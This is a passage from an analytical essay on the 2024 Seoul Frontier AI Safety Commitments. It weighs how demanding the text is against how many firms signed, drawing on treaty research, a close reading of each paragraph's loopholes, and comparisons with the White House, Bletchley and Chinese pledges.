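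The Seoul commitments satisfy Gilligan's main condition, since no firm has to adopt another's thresholds. The first prediction is therefore that depth will vary, with keen firms writing demanding frameworks and reluctant firms writing light ones. The prediction also implies that a company such as Anthropic will not weaken its framework because a firm with no earlier safety policy has signed the same text. It would count against the prediction if all the frameworks were about as light as the lightest.

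Gilligan's stronger result, that keen members do more when a reluctant one joins, probably doesn't apply to the Seoul commitments. In the model, keen members cut more as part of a package that includes a cut by state 5. The Seoul signatories did not bargain over the contents of one another's frameworks, and any of them could have stayed out without stopping the rest. A firm that could easily have done more may also adopt a light framework, because no monitor checks its claim that it cannot yet define a strict threshold.

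### The record of environmental treaties

In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested whether demanding treaties put countries off. They collected 211 environmental treaties and protocols that were open to every country and counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006. They also recorded whether each text contained features such as a numerical target or a monitoring system. They then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the number of ratifications, holding constant the other features, how long the treaty had been open, its subject, and whether it protected something that countries share, such as the atmosphere.

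| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, quantified obligations | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Specific obligations lowered participation, consistent with the trade-off. Monitoring and enforcement did not, although Bernauer and colleagues had predicted that governments would resent both as limits on their autonomy. Financial or technological assistance raised participation substantially, especially when it was for developing countries. Treaties with dispute settlement procedures also attracted more members, perhaps because governments value a neutral interpretation of unclear rules. The result for secretariats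 surprised the researchers, who had expected poorer countries to welcome a secretariat's support, but it disappeared when they excluded protocols and analyzed only the 143 free-standing treaties.

Bernauer and colleagues concluded that negotiators "do not necessarily have to water down global treaties" to get more participation. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the estimates for monitoring and enforcement are imprecise. Their standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of more than two-fifths, so these provisions could easily have a moderate deterrent effect. Bernauer and colleagues also concede that many of the provisions may exist mostly on paper, in which case countries had no reason to fear them.

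The yes-or-no coding also does not fully measure depth, because a specific obligation can still be shallow. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement set exact numbers but required little of either side. A count of ratifications does not fully measure breadth, since a tiny country that emits almost nothing counts as much as the United States.

Selection is a more serious problem. The 211 treaties in the data are only those that governments managed to negotiate, so they exclude any proposal so demanding that talks collapsed or nobody put it on the agenda. Negotiators may also have softened a text in advance to bring in as many countries as possible. Either way, the treaties in the data will be those whose demands most countries could accept, and comparing them will understate how much demanding terms deter countries.

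Bernauer and colleagues reply that if negotiators had removed everything objectionable, all the treaties would have attracted about the same number of countries, but the number ranged from 1 to 180. They also found much the same pattern among rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies. The range shows that negotiators often misjudge what other countries will accept, or don't try to please them all. Negotiators may still soften some texts, though, and the researchers accept that they have probably underestimated the effect of specific obligations. They also suspect that negotiators add assistance to treaties that need many poor countries as members. If so, the enormous figure for assistance partly reflects which treaties sought wide membership.

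The second prediction is that vague obligations made it easier to collect signatures at Seoul. The signatories promised to set thresholds, but each chooses its own level. Under the rule that Bernauer and colleagues used for treaties, this would not count as a specific obligation. If their estimate applied to firms, a text with numerical limits would have attracted about fourteen signatories instead of twenty, with an uncertainty range of ten to nineteen. This is only a rough guide, because companies have different reasons for signing than countries do, and the British and South Korean governments were dealing with a few dozen firms at most, many of which they already knew.

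The same data offer little support for leaving out a monitor to attract signatories, since treaties with monitoring attracted no fewer than those without. But monitoring in environmental treaties often relies on reports that members write themselves. An inspector with access to an unreleased model would be far more intrusive, and firms might well have refused to accept one.

### Starting small

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's 1998 article concerns how agreements develop over time. They expected agreements that start small to become deeper than those that start with many members. In their approach, the most committed states set the rules first and admit other states as they become more willing to accept those rules.

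In the example of the eleven polluters, the five cleanest states have a limit of 3. If the next state joins while it still wants to pollute 6 units, the middle of the group moves up to between 3 and 4, and the limit rises with it. If the members make it wait until it would be content with 3, the limit stays the same, and the group gains breadth without losing depth. However, the water stays dirtier in the meantime, and some states may never become willing to join on those terms.

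World trade is an obvious test of the theory, and at first seems to contradict it. Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016) report that governments completed eight rounds of negotiations over nearly seventy years under the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). The average tariff on industrial goods fell below 4 percent, while membership rose from 23 to 161. The ninth round, which began in Doha in 2001, then stalled.

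An agreement with low tariffs may still have little effect on trade, because governments can protect their industries in other ways. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in a draft of *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, therefore measured depth in practice by how much more two countries traded when both were members. They applied a gravity model, which estimates how much two countries would normally trade, to data from 1948 to 2012. In their main results, the GATT had its largest effect when it had about ten members, raising trade between them by roughly 20 percent. By the time it reached about 60 members, around 1964, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Similarly, the WTO's effect was strongest in 1995, when it had 98 members, and had faded by 2005, when it had about 148.

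They blame consensus decision-making. Each new member gained a veto over new rules, so governments could not agree to ban the newer forms of protection that were replacing tariffs. The WTO dropped the old veto over dispute rulings, but any member can still block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 only one judge remained on a body that needs three to hear a case.

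Bearce and colleagues argue that deepening an institution becomes harder as it widens, but remains possible. The talks that created the WTO are an awkward case for this account because they produced a deeper agreement with about a hundred members. Bearce and colleagues explain that the United States and the European Community used their economic power to force a conclusion.

The statistical evidence also has weaknesses. With another common estimation method, the GATT had no measurable effect at any size, so it showed no trade-off, although the WTO's effect still declined. With a third set of data and controls, the GATT's effect shrank but never vanished. The number of members also rose almost every year, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of time. Trade agreements may matter less once members have made the easy tariff cuts. The researchers control for each country's own trends,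 but this doesn't settle whether membership lost its value because of new members or for some other reason that arose in the same decades. Even so, Bearce and Eldredge reached the same conclusion in the published version of the paper.

The European Union's members have integrated more closely even as their number has grown. Gilligan suggests that this may be partly because they gave up identical rules in some areas. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts goods that meet another member's standards, without first having to adopt a common standard. The Seoul commitments are similarly flexible, which should make them less difficult to deepen later than the GATT was.

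Seoul nevertheless started wide, with sixteen firms at once, and the four that joined in 2025 signed the same text. The governments could instead have begun with the few developers that already had frameworks, asked them to agree on stricter common terms, and admitted others later on those terms. The third prediction is that starting wide may hinder later deepening. The signatories have no council in which one firm could veto another's plans, so a keen firm can always tighten its own framework. But to replace the common text with a more demanding one, the signatories would have to either satisfy the least willing firms or go ahead without them.

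Trade offers a precedent for making deeper agreements in smaller groups. Bearce and colleagues found, in most of their estimates, that smaller trade pacts, many of them regional, raised trade between their members more than the GATT or the WTO did. They suggest that governments turned to these pacts because the global system could not give them the depth they wanted. If AI developers behave the same way, those that want stricter common rules will agree on them in smaller groups and leave the Seoul commitments unchanged.

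## How much the Seoul text demanded

How much the twenty signatures mean depends on how much the text required of the firms. Judging the text's depth on paper takes a close reading of the terms and some idea of what each firm was already doing in May 2024.

### The eight paragraphs

AGORA has a copy of the text that the first sixteen firms signed. For each numbered paragraph, the table shows what a firm promises, who decides whether it has kept the promise, and what gives it discretion.

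| | What the firm promises | Who judges | What loosens the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | To assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, and always before deployment | The firm | Assessment before and during training, and attention to outside evaluations, only "as appropriate" |
| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them, give specific examples, and monitor how close its models come | The firm, with input from "trusted actors" | The firm picks the level; it consults its government "as appropriate" |
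| III | To state how it will find and apply mitigations | The firm | No minimum standard |
| IV | To set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and to stop if it cannot keep the risk below it | The firm | The firm assesses the remaining risk itself |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to carry out I to IV | The firm | No amount or measure |
| VI | To adhere to I to V, with assigned roles and enough resources | The firm | The firm decides what is "sufficient" |
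| VII | To report publicly on how it carries out I to VI | The firm decides what to publish, and the public can read it | Exceptions for risk and commercial secrets |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders help assess its risks, its framework and its compliance | Anyone who reads the explanation | "How, if at all" |

In paragraphs I to VI, the firm judges its own performance. Outsiders can still check some of it, because they can see when a firm has published no thresholds, or thresholds without examples. They have much less evidence for judging whether a risk assessment was honest or a mitigation adequate.

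The verbs also differ in strength. Firms "will" assess risks and set thresholds, but they "should" explain those thresholds, give examples, and seek input on them. "Commit" appears as a verb only once in the eight paragraphs, where firms promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds.

### Wording that gives firms room

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times. Its most important use is in paragraph I, where firms must assess a model before deploying it but need to do so before and during training only "as appropriate". Some dangers arise before release, since a thief could steal an unreleased model's weights, or the developer's own staff could use the model internally before anyone has tested it properly. The signatories also left "deploy" undefined, so a firm that uses a new model internally could argue that it has not yet deployed it.

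There are decent reasons for some of this latitude. Tests on a half-trained model may reveal little, and the signatories answer to very different home governments, some of which may have no office able to judge a threshold for biological risk. But "as appropriate" leaves each firm to decide when a step is appropriate, and the phrase spread to the firms' own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the twelve frameworks companies had published used it or similar wording for decisions as serious as pausing development.

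Paragraph IV allows a firm to continue with a model that has reached a threshold only if the firm assesses that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. A firm that honestly misjudges the risk has therefore kept its promise, and a firm that wants to release a profitable model decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, contrasted this with the regulation of medicines, where drug companies contribute evidence but a regulator decides whether it is sufficient and can take a product off the market. Eleanor Lightbody, who runs the legal software company Luminance, said in the same article that AI companies could not "mark their own homework".

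Paragraph VII allows two exceptions to public reporting. Firms may withhold information that would increase risk, which is hard to object to, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. They may also withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society. The firm weighs its own losses against the public's gain, and the public cannot check the result because it hasn't seen the information. The signatories partly made up for this by saying that they should share what they withhold with trusted actors, such as their home governments, but only as appropriate. A firm could therefore cite commercial secrecy to the public and decide that its government did not need to know either.

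In paragraph VIII, firms promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in judging their risks, their frameworks and their compliance. This requires only disclosure, so a firm that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so, though it may be reluctant to publish that admission.

The broadest qualification is a clause before the numbered paragraphs, which says that the signatories' approaches, as detailed in paragraphs I to VIII, "may evolve" if the firms publish their reasons. Read literally, the clause leaves only the three general outcomes fixed. A firm could revise any of the eight paragraphs as it applies to itself, including the promise to stop, and could raise a threshold that one of its models was about to reach.

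On a more charitable reading, the signatories had scientific progress in mind, and a firm that loosened a threshold because a competitor was catching up would be abusing the clause. But the signatories did not limit the reasons a firm may give. The duty to publish reasons still matters because it gives critics something to argue with. Its value depends on firms marking their changes clearly. Stelling and colleagues found that without change logs and justifications, outsiders could not easily tell adaptation from weakening.

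The Seoul text does not define "severe risks", and statements that executives gave to the UK government suggest that the signatories did not all have the same dangers in mind. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, listed false information, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop, and wanted to prioritise the risks "most likely to create problems". The existing frameworks, by contrast, covered biological weapons and automated cyberattacks.

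### What the demanding parts require

Paragraph II sets the most demanding duty that applies from the first day. A firm has to name a level of risk it would not accept, explain how it chose that level, and describe specific situations in which a model would pose that risk. These descriptions are useful because outsiders can compare later models with them. The signatories added in a closing definition that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but did not say by whom. The UK government's 2023 paper was stricter on this point and recommended thresholds on which different observers with the same information would agree.

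The difficulty is that each firm chooses its own thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) includes one for models that can significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat and another for models that can significantly help an expert develop a novel one. Suppose one firm adopts both thresholds and another adopts only the one for experts. If a model significantly helped non-experts but not experts, the first firm would have to act, while the other could release the model without breaking its commitment.

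Beth Barnes, the head of METR, welcomed the agreement because many parties had agreed to set "red lines". Each would draw its own, however, and Tech Monitor noted that they had not settled on a common and precise definition. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, supported the commitments but thought thresholds also needed to be interoperable, so that safety in one place would protect people elsewhere. In 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reported that firms' thresholds were often impossible to compare or audit, so a company could justify its pace of release while claiming to meet much the same commitments as its competitors.

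The promise in paragraph IV to stop altogether is the most striking in the text. It covers development as well as release, with no exception for a firm that would lose its lead by stopping. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it as "a strong pre-commitment" that ensures emergency prevention comes before commercial pressure. But the promise does not ensure this, because it takes effect only if the firm sets a threshold low enough for its model to reach, runs tests that show the model has reached it, and then concludes that no available mitigation would be sufficient. Commercial pressure can influence the firm at each step.

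The promise was also easy to make in May 2024. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, which announced Google DeepMind's policy, that the risks the policy addressed were beyond the reach of models at the time. A firm could promise to stop at a point it did not expect to reach soon, and give up nothing until it got there. In the models of self-enforcing agreements, parties are tempted to break their promises in every period. Here the temptation would come all at once, years after the signing, when a firm had a finished and very valuable model ready to release.

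### The frontier as an exit

The signatories' definition limits all of these duties to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. On a strict reading, a firm whose best model only matches the leaders' models of a year earlier has no frontier model, so none of the eight paragraphs applies to it. Even its duty to publish a framework is doubtful, because the framework is meant to show how the firm has developed its frontier models responsibly.

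The definition lists no models and sets no benchmark score, amount of training computation or date, so a firm can decide for itself whether it is covered. It is also unclear how to classify a model with uneven abilities, such as one that equals the best at writing software but lags well behind in biology.

A firm would struggle to argue openly that it need not publish a framework because its models are not frontier models. It signed a document that refers to "their frontier AI models", and the British government announced that each signatory would publish a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counted eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to keep that promise, and did not distinguish there between firms at the frontier and firms behind it. Still, a company that publishes nothing can stay silent and make the argument only if someone asks.

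The definition is also a poor guide to which models are dangerous. A model behind the frontier adds little risk only if someone planning a cyberattack could get the same help from a better one. If the leading developers train their models to refuse and watch for misuse, a weaker model without safeguards may be the most useful one an attacker can get. Under the Seoul definition, the duties attached to a model can lapse when a competitor releases something stronger, even though the older model can still help a novice make a weapon just as well as before.

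### Three starting points

The depth of the commitments also depends on what each firm was already doing. Of the sixteen firms that signed in May 2024, METR counted three that had released detailed policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's 27-page Preparedness Framework followed on 18 December, the same date as Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement.

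The Seoul text required almost nothing new of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company had already committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Its policy also defined catastrophe more specifically than the Seoul text, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* allowed the company to release only models whose risk it scored "medium" or below after mitigation, and to continue developing only those it scored "high" or below. OpenAI (2025) restated both rules in its update on voluntary commitments for the Paris summit.

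According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from the three existing frameworks. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice-president, praised them at the time for promoting wider use of practices like those her company had adopted the year before. In effect, the companies that already had frameworks were inviting the others to adopt similar practices.

Google is a partial exception. DeepMind described its framework as exploratory and only aimed to implement it by early 2025. If safeguards were not ready when a model neared a threshold, DeepMind would put the work on hold or add other protocols. It had defined levels of mitigation but left matching them to thresholds for later. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, an essay from the week before the summit, noted that the document used "aim" a lot and "commit" never. By signing in Seoul,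 Google accepted a firmer duty to say how it would apply mitigations, and made a promise to stop that it had not made in those terms four days earlier.

A baseline taken on the day of signing also misses part of what the process achieved if the summit prompted DeepMind's framework. The essay speculated that DeepMind had hurried to publish before the summit, and Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the framework there. Downs and colleagues treated emissions cuts that came before ratification as a sign that the Montreal Protocol was shallow. But early action can also mean that governments' preparations were working, and the date alone cannot show which explanation is right.

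The gap was wider for the large companies that had general AI policies but no framework, chiefly Amazon, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Samsung. Four of the five had already made related voluntary commitments, which the White House announced. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did so in July 2023, along with Anthropic, Google, Inflection and OpenAI, and IBM joined them that September. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists internal and external security testing before release among these commitments, along with sharing safety information. The Seoul list of best practices opens with much the same two items, so that part of the text added little for these four companies.

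On thresholds, the Seoul text went beyond what Meta and Microsoft were already doing. According to the essay on DeepMind, Meta had begun to test its Llama 3 models for dangerous capabilities, but had not said what it would do if it found any. Microsoft and OpenAI had together defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release, but Microsoft had not disclosed them. In Seoul, Meta and Microsoft promised to publish and explain their thresholds. Paragraph IV could be especially demanding for Meta, which gives away the weights of its Llama models. According to DeepMind's framework, anyone who has a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards. A company that releases weights therefore has fewer mitigations available, and is more likely to have to withhold a model that reaches a serious threshold.

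Small or new firms, such as Cohere, Mistral AI, xAI and Zhipu AI, would have had to change the most to follow all eight paragraphs. Naver and G42, which are large companies but newer to this kind of safety work, fall somewhere in between. Carrying out a framework takes more work than writing one, and DeepMind's first was only six pages long. DeepMind meant to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective training computation and every three months of further tuning. A company needs specialists to design such tests and staff to act on the results. Later guidance made the task somewhat easier, including Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson's *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute, which summarises how to write an effective framework.

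Small developers were also the most able to claim that they were not at the frontier. The commitments could require more of them than of any other developers, or nothing, depending on how they applied the definition of the frontier to themselves.

These comparisons all use companies' practices at signing as the baseline. Measured against where companies were already heading, as in the example of a country whose emissions are already falling, the text looks shallower. Three developers had published frameworks within eight months, the British government had been asking for them since before Bletchley, and Meta was already running some of the tests. Some of the large firms would probably have produced a framework eventually without the commitments. This seems less likely for Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute, which faced much less such pressure.

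The commitments may have had a benefit even for firms that already had frameworks. Before Seoul, Anthropic or OpenAI could have dropped its framework and broken a promise only to the public. Afterwards, it would also have been abandoning an agreement that two governments had announced. The commitments therefore had some depth for any firm that competition would otherwise have led to give up its framework, though the clause on evolving approaches made it fairly easy to weaken a framework without abandoning it.

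### Shallow, or merely unenforced?

People who criticised the commitments in 2024 disagreed about what was wrong with them. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Seoul's Global AI Summit* (2024), considered the measures "broadly good" and found none especially weak or missing, but objected that they were not binding. Jamie Moles, a manager at the security firm ExtraHop, told Infosecurity Magazine that they were "empty promises" and complained of vague principles such as "secure, trustworthy, ethical". That describes the text poorly, since only "trustworthy" appears in it, once, in the opening sentence. He made a stronger point in Computer Weekly's review, noting that OpenAI had just disbanded its team on long-term risks about a year after creating it.

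Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data thought industries use voluntary rules to stave off mandatory ones. Davies worried that companies would write the rules before governments had any leverage, since a firm in a voluntary system can always "walk away". The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, noted that each company would decide for itself which risks were intolerable, but was more impressed that Chinese and American companies had accepted the same terms.

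Enforcement alone would still have left gaps in the commitments, contrary to what ControlAI's position implied. Under the same wording, an inspector appointed by the two host governments, with full access to every signatory and the power to fine them, could have punished a firm that published no framework, gave no explanation or examples for its thresholds, or released a model after finding that its own threshold had been breached and that it had no mitigation available. The inspector would have had no grounds for action against a firm that set its thresholds very high, involved no outsiders and said so, or raised a threshold and published its reasons.

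California's later law, SB 53, also relies on developers' own frameworks. A large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law exposes firms with strict frameworks to more financial risk than firms with vague ones, which face very little.

The duty to publish a framework with explained thresholds was deep for most signatories, but it was unenforced, since anyone could check compliance and nobody had the job of doing so. The best practices, the promises to invest and assign resources, and the explanation of outside involvement were shallow for nearly everyone. The promise to stop was as deep as each firm chose to make it. The text was shallow on how much danger a firm may accept. A monitor could have made firms keep to their thresholds, but making those thresholds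 strict would have required different terms.

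## Whether light demands drew firms in

The Seoul text let each firm decide how much danger it would accept, and twenty firms signed it. If these light demands drew firms in, fewer would have signed a text that required common thresholds or outside inspection. This cannot be tested directly, because only one text went out for signature. The next best evidence is how the same firms answered other requests, which developers stayed away from Seoul, and how the hosts and the firms wrote the text.

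| Request | What firms promised | Firms that joined |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 to July 2024 | Eight practices, such as security testing before release | 16 |
| Testing agreement at Bletchley, November 2023 | Access for British government testers before release | 4, reportedly |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 and February 2025 | Much the same eight practices, plus a published framework with thresholds | 20 |
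| Seoul AI Business Pledge, May 2024 | Responsible development and a sharing of AI's benefits | 14 |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Much of the Seoul text, without the thresholds | 17 |

The number of signatories doesn't fall steadily as pledges become more demanding. The Seoul commitments have the most signatories and one of the more demanding texts. However, the organisers of each pledge approached different firms, so the totals mean little without looking at which firms signed each one.

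### The White House list

Seven companies accepted the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. All eight practices in those commitments reappear, in the same order, in Seoul's list of best practices. The list keeps the American spelling of "prioritize", although the document otherwise uses British spellings such as "organisations". The Seoul signatories also made heavier promises: the framework, the thresholds and the duty to stop.

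All seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023 also signed in Seoul. Of the September group, Cohere and IBM signed in May 2024 and NVIDIA the following February. Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI did not sign, and neither did Apple. The heavier promises may have put them off, but more likely the hosts had little reason to ask them. Palantir and Salesforce, for example, mainly sell business software, and the Seoul text covers only general-purpose models at the frontier. Among the American companies that were building such models in 2023, the extra promises seem to have deterred none. This is a limited test, though, because each firm could set its own thresholds, which kept the added demands small.

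The White House also changed the scope of its list between the two rounds. The July version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which is a heavier duty for a firm behind the leaders because it applies to that firm's next improvement. Cohere, IBM and NVIDIA accepted it. The Seoul commitments returned to an industry-wide frontier, which can exempt lagging firms, but these three had already signed without that exemption.

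*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well companies kept their promises. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if the company itself had published evidence by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent, although Apple had signed only about five months before the cutoff.

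The July 2023 group averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act on the commitments, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted them better. If they are right, the list grew by adding firms that were further from its standards and did not move very close to them. This is roughly what one would expect of an agreement that gains members by demanding little.

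Companies scored highest on promises that took no extra effort to keep. All sixteen described what their models could do, which companies do anyway to sell them. All sixteen also belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of the eleven may have had good security without disclosing it, since the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight headings.

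These scores also weaken the inference that firms signed because the demands were light. A firm that intends to keep a promise cares how strict it is, but one that expects nobody to check may sign a strict promise as readily as a light one. If so, a stricter Seoul text might have had just as many signatories but less compliance.

### Access for government testers

A promise to let government testers examine a model before release is much easier to check, because the testers know whether they received the model. It is hard to establish which firms made that promise at Bletchley, because the UK government's statement on testing, which nine of the later signatories joined, contains specific plans for governments but none for companies.

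A week later, ministers made a stronger claim. According to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models and had committed to allow tests before deployment. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* attributes the promise of pre-release access to Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and dates it to before the summit. So nine companies accepted a general statement, and perhaps four made a specific commitment. This could be because firms avoid promises that others can check, but it could equally be because the British government asked only the four developers whose models it most wanted to see.

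The delay in giving access, which Politico reported in April 2024, is open to the same doubt, because the firms may never have promised that access. UK AISI, the government institute that ran the tests, gave a more favourable account. When it published its April 2024 results, it wrote that it had already examined one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported the total that November, but the sixteen may include models already on the market, like those in the April exercise.

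By September 2025 the companies' preferences appeared to have shifted again, from safety pledges to voluntary model testing. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, interpreted the shift as part of an effort to keep strict British and American rules away. Testing involves more outside checking than a pledge does, but a government tester normally works in private, on terms the company has agreed to. Anyone can quote a published pledge against the firm that made it. In August 2025, for example, Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a charge that could not be made against a developer that never signed.

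### The developers that stayed out

As of June 2026, the UK government's page on the commitments listed no new signatories since the four that joined in February 2025. The most important companies missing from the list are China's DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Alibaba-backed Moonshot. All four were already serious developers when the Paris summit opened. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot had released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1, and judged Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 arguably world-class. He had no doubt that Chinese companies were building frontier models.

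The demands of signing do not explain their absence, since Alibaba could have met the main promise with a short document whose thresholds it chose itself. Singer reports that the people behind the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, having realised how much depended on them, and the UK government recorded that top Chinese companies attended in person. Singer doesn't say which companies were approached. DeepSeek was still little known in May 2024 and may not have been invited, but Alibaba would have been hard to overlook.

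In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies accepted a set of AI Safety Commitments similar to Seoul's, announced by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. Singer found some language identical to Seoul's, along with similar promises on red-teaming and transparency. The Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models, but it leaves out Seoul's risk thresholds and what a firm must do on reaching them.

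The lighter text brought in a firm that the heavier one had not, but the two texts also had different sponsors, so this is not clear evidence for the attraction claim. Singer explains that Chinese industry pledges usually follow government priorities, and that an earlier pledge from the same industry alliance laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese developer therefore had a practical reason to sign a pledge that its own regulator favoured, and much less reason to sign one from the British and South Korean governments.

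The sponsor seems the better explanation, because Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all accepted the red lines. They are start-ups, though, and a larger company may have had more to lose. Singer himself suggests that Beijing might find red lines too restrictive when it wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

The promise to stop may also have looked burdensome to DeepSeek because, like Meta, it releases its model weights openly. But Meta signed, and so did the Technology Innovation Institute, another open developer. The light demands did not draw in every important developer, although some that faced heavier demands still signed.

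### Other reasons to sign

The hosts invited the firms. The UK government's announcement names the sixteen that accepted and none that declined, so outsiders cannot work out an acceptance rate. The hosts' influence shows in the Seoul AI Business Pledge from the same week, which The Korea Times (2024) described as in line with the frontier commitments. Six of its 14 signatories were South Korean, whereas only Samsung and Naver represented the country on the frontier list. The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024), a newsletter whose writer attended the summit, guessed that the emphasis on frontier AI had short-changed South Korea's technology sector.

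The hosts also wanted a long and varied list for its own sake. In its announcement, the British government promoted an "expanded list of signatories" compared with Bletchley, and Sunak stressed that the companies came from many parts of the world. The British technology ministry listed the regions again when it responded to Computer Weekly's doubts about voluntary promises.

In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) try to explain why countries have signed hundreds of environmental treaties with no effective monitoring or enforcement, even though negotiating them is slow and expensive. In their model, a government negotiates a treaty, an election follows, and the winner decides whether to comply. Strong penalties would make either party comply, so the treaty wouldn't affect how people vote. If the penalties are weak, only the greener party would comply, and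 the treaty becomes an election issue. A government of either party can design a weak treaty that helps it win. The model also predicts that governments will promise more than they would without elections, partly to make up for the chance that a successor ignores the promise.

This mechanism concerns states and does not apply to Seoul, because a British election could not change whether Samsung published a framework. But the more general point, that negotiators can gain from the signing itself whatever happens later, does apply. Sunak's government, then in its last months, had an obvious use for a "world first". A promise to halt development altogether that nobody enforces also resembles the model's treaties, which are ambitious on paper and weak in practice.

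The firms gave their own reasons in the same announcement. Zhipu's chief executive spoke of responsibility, G42's technology chief was "proud to join this coalition", and IBM's privacy officer was proud to continue the company's "international engagement". These statements show how the companies wanted officials and customers to see them, but they are a poor guide to motives. Being listed beside Google and OpenAI is itself a benefit to a young or little-known firm. Signing was also a way to get to know the people who might later write the rules. Lee Jong-ho, the South Korean science minister, said he hoped the companies would go on talking with governments and their safety institutes.

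The hope of heading off regulation probably mattered too. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that most governments apart from the European Union and China had chosen not to make binding rules for advanced AI. American companies, which made up over half of the first sixteen signatories, therefore still had regulation to head off. This cannot explain the whole list, because Mistral and Zhipu signed even though binding rules existed or were on the way at home. IBM called for "effective regulation" in its statement, while Nick Clegg of Meta asked for "continued streamlining of international initiatives", which suggests that he would have been happy with fewer sets of rules.

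These motives are consistent with light demands having drawn firms in. As with the reluctant countries in the climate example, a small reward, such as a photograph with a prime minister or a place on a distinguished list, is enough only when the promise is easy to keep. But which firms signed had more to do with who asked them and what each stood to gain at home than with how light the demands were.

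### How the text came about

There is no known first-hand account of the negotiations by an official or anyone at a company. Lee said that the companies had established the commitments with the two governments, so the firms had some part in the terms. According to The Guardian, the parties had largely settled the summit's agreements before delegates reached South Korea, and the event mainly provided a deadline and a stage that gave everyone a motive to sign. Neither account shows what anyone asked for but did not get.

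Some of the Seoul wording is lighter than the White House wording. Under the White House list, companies undertook to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and on safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing. The equivalent line in Seoul covers only the first three subjects. The White House list also had companies establish or join a forum for sharing information, whereas the Seoul signatories agreed only "to work toward information sharing".

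Nine of the sixteen firms had already accepted the fuller wording in Washington, so any softening would have been meant for the other seven: G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. But the drafters may only have been shortening the text, since the numbered paragraphs of the Seoul text cover risk assessment and public reporting at greater length.

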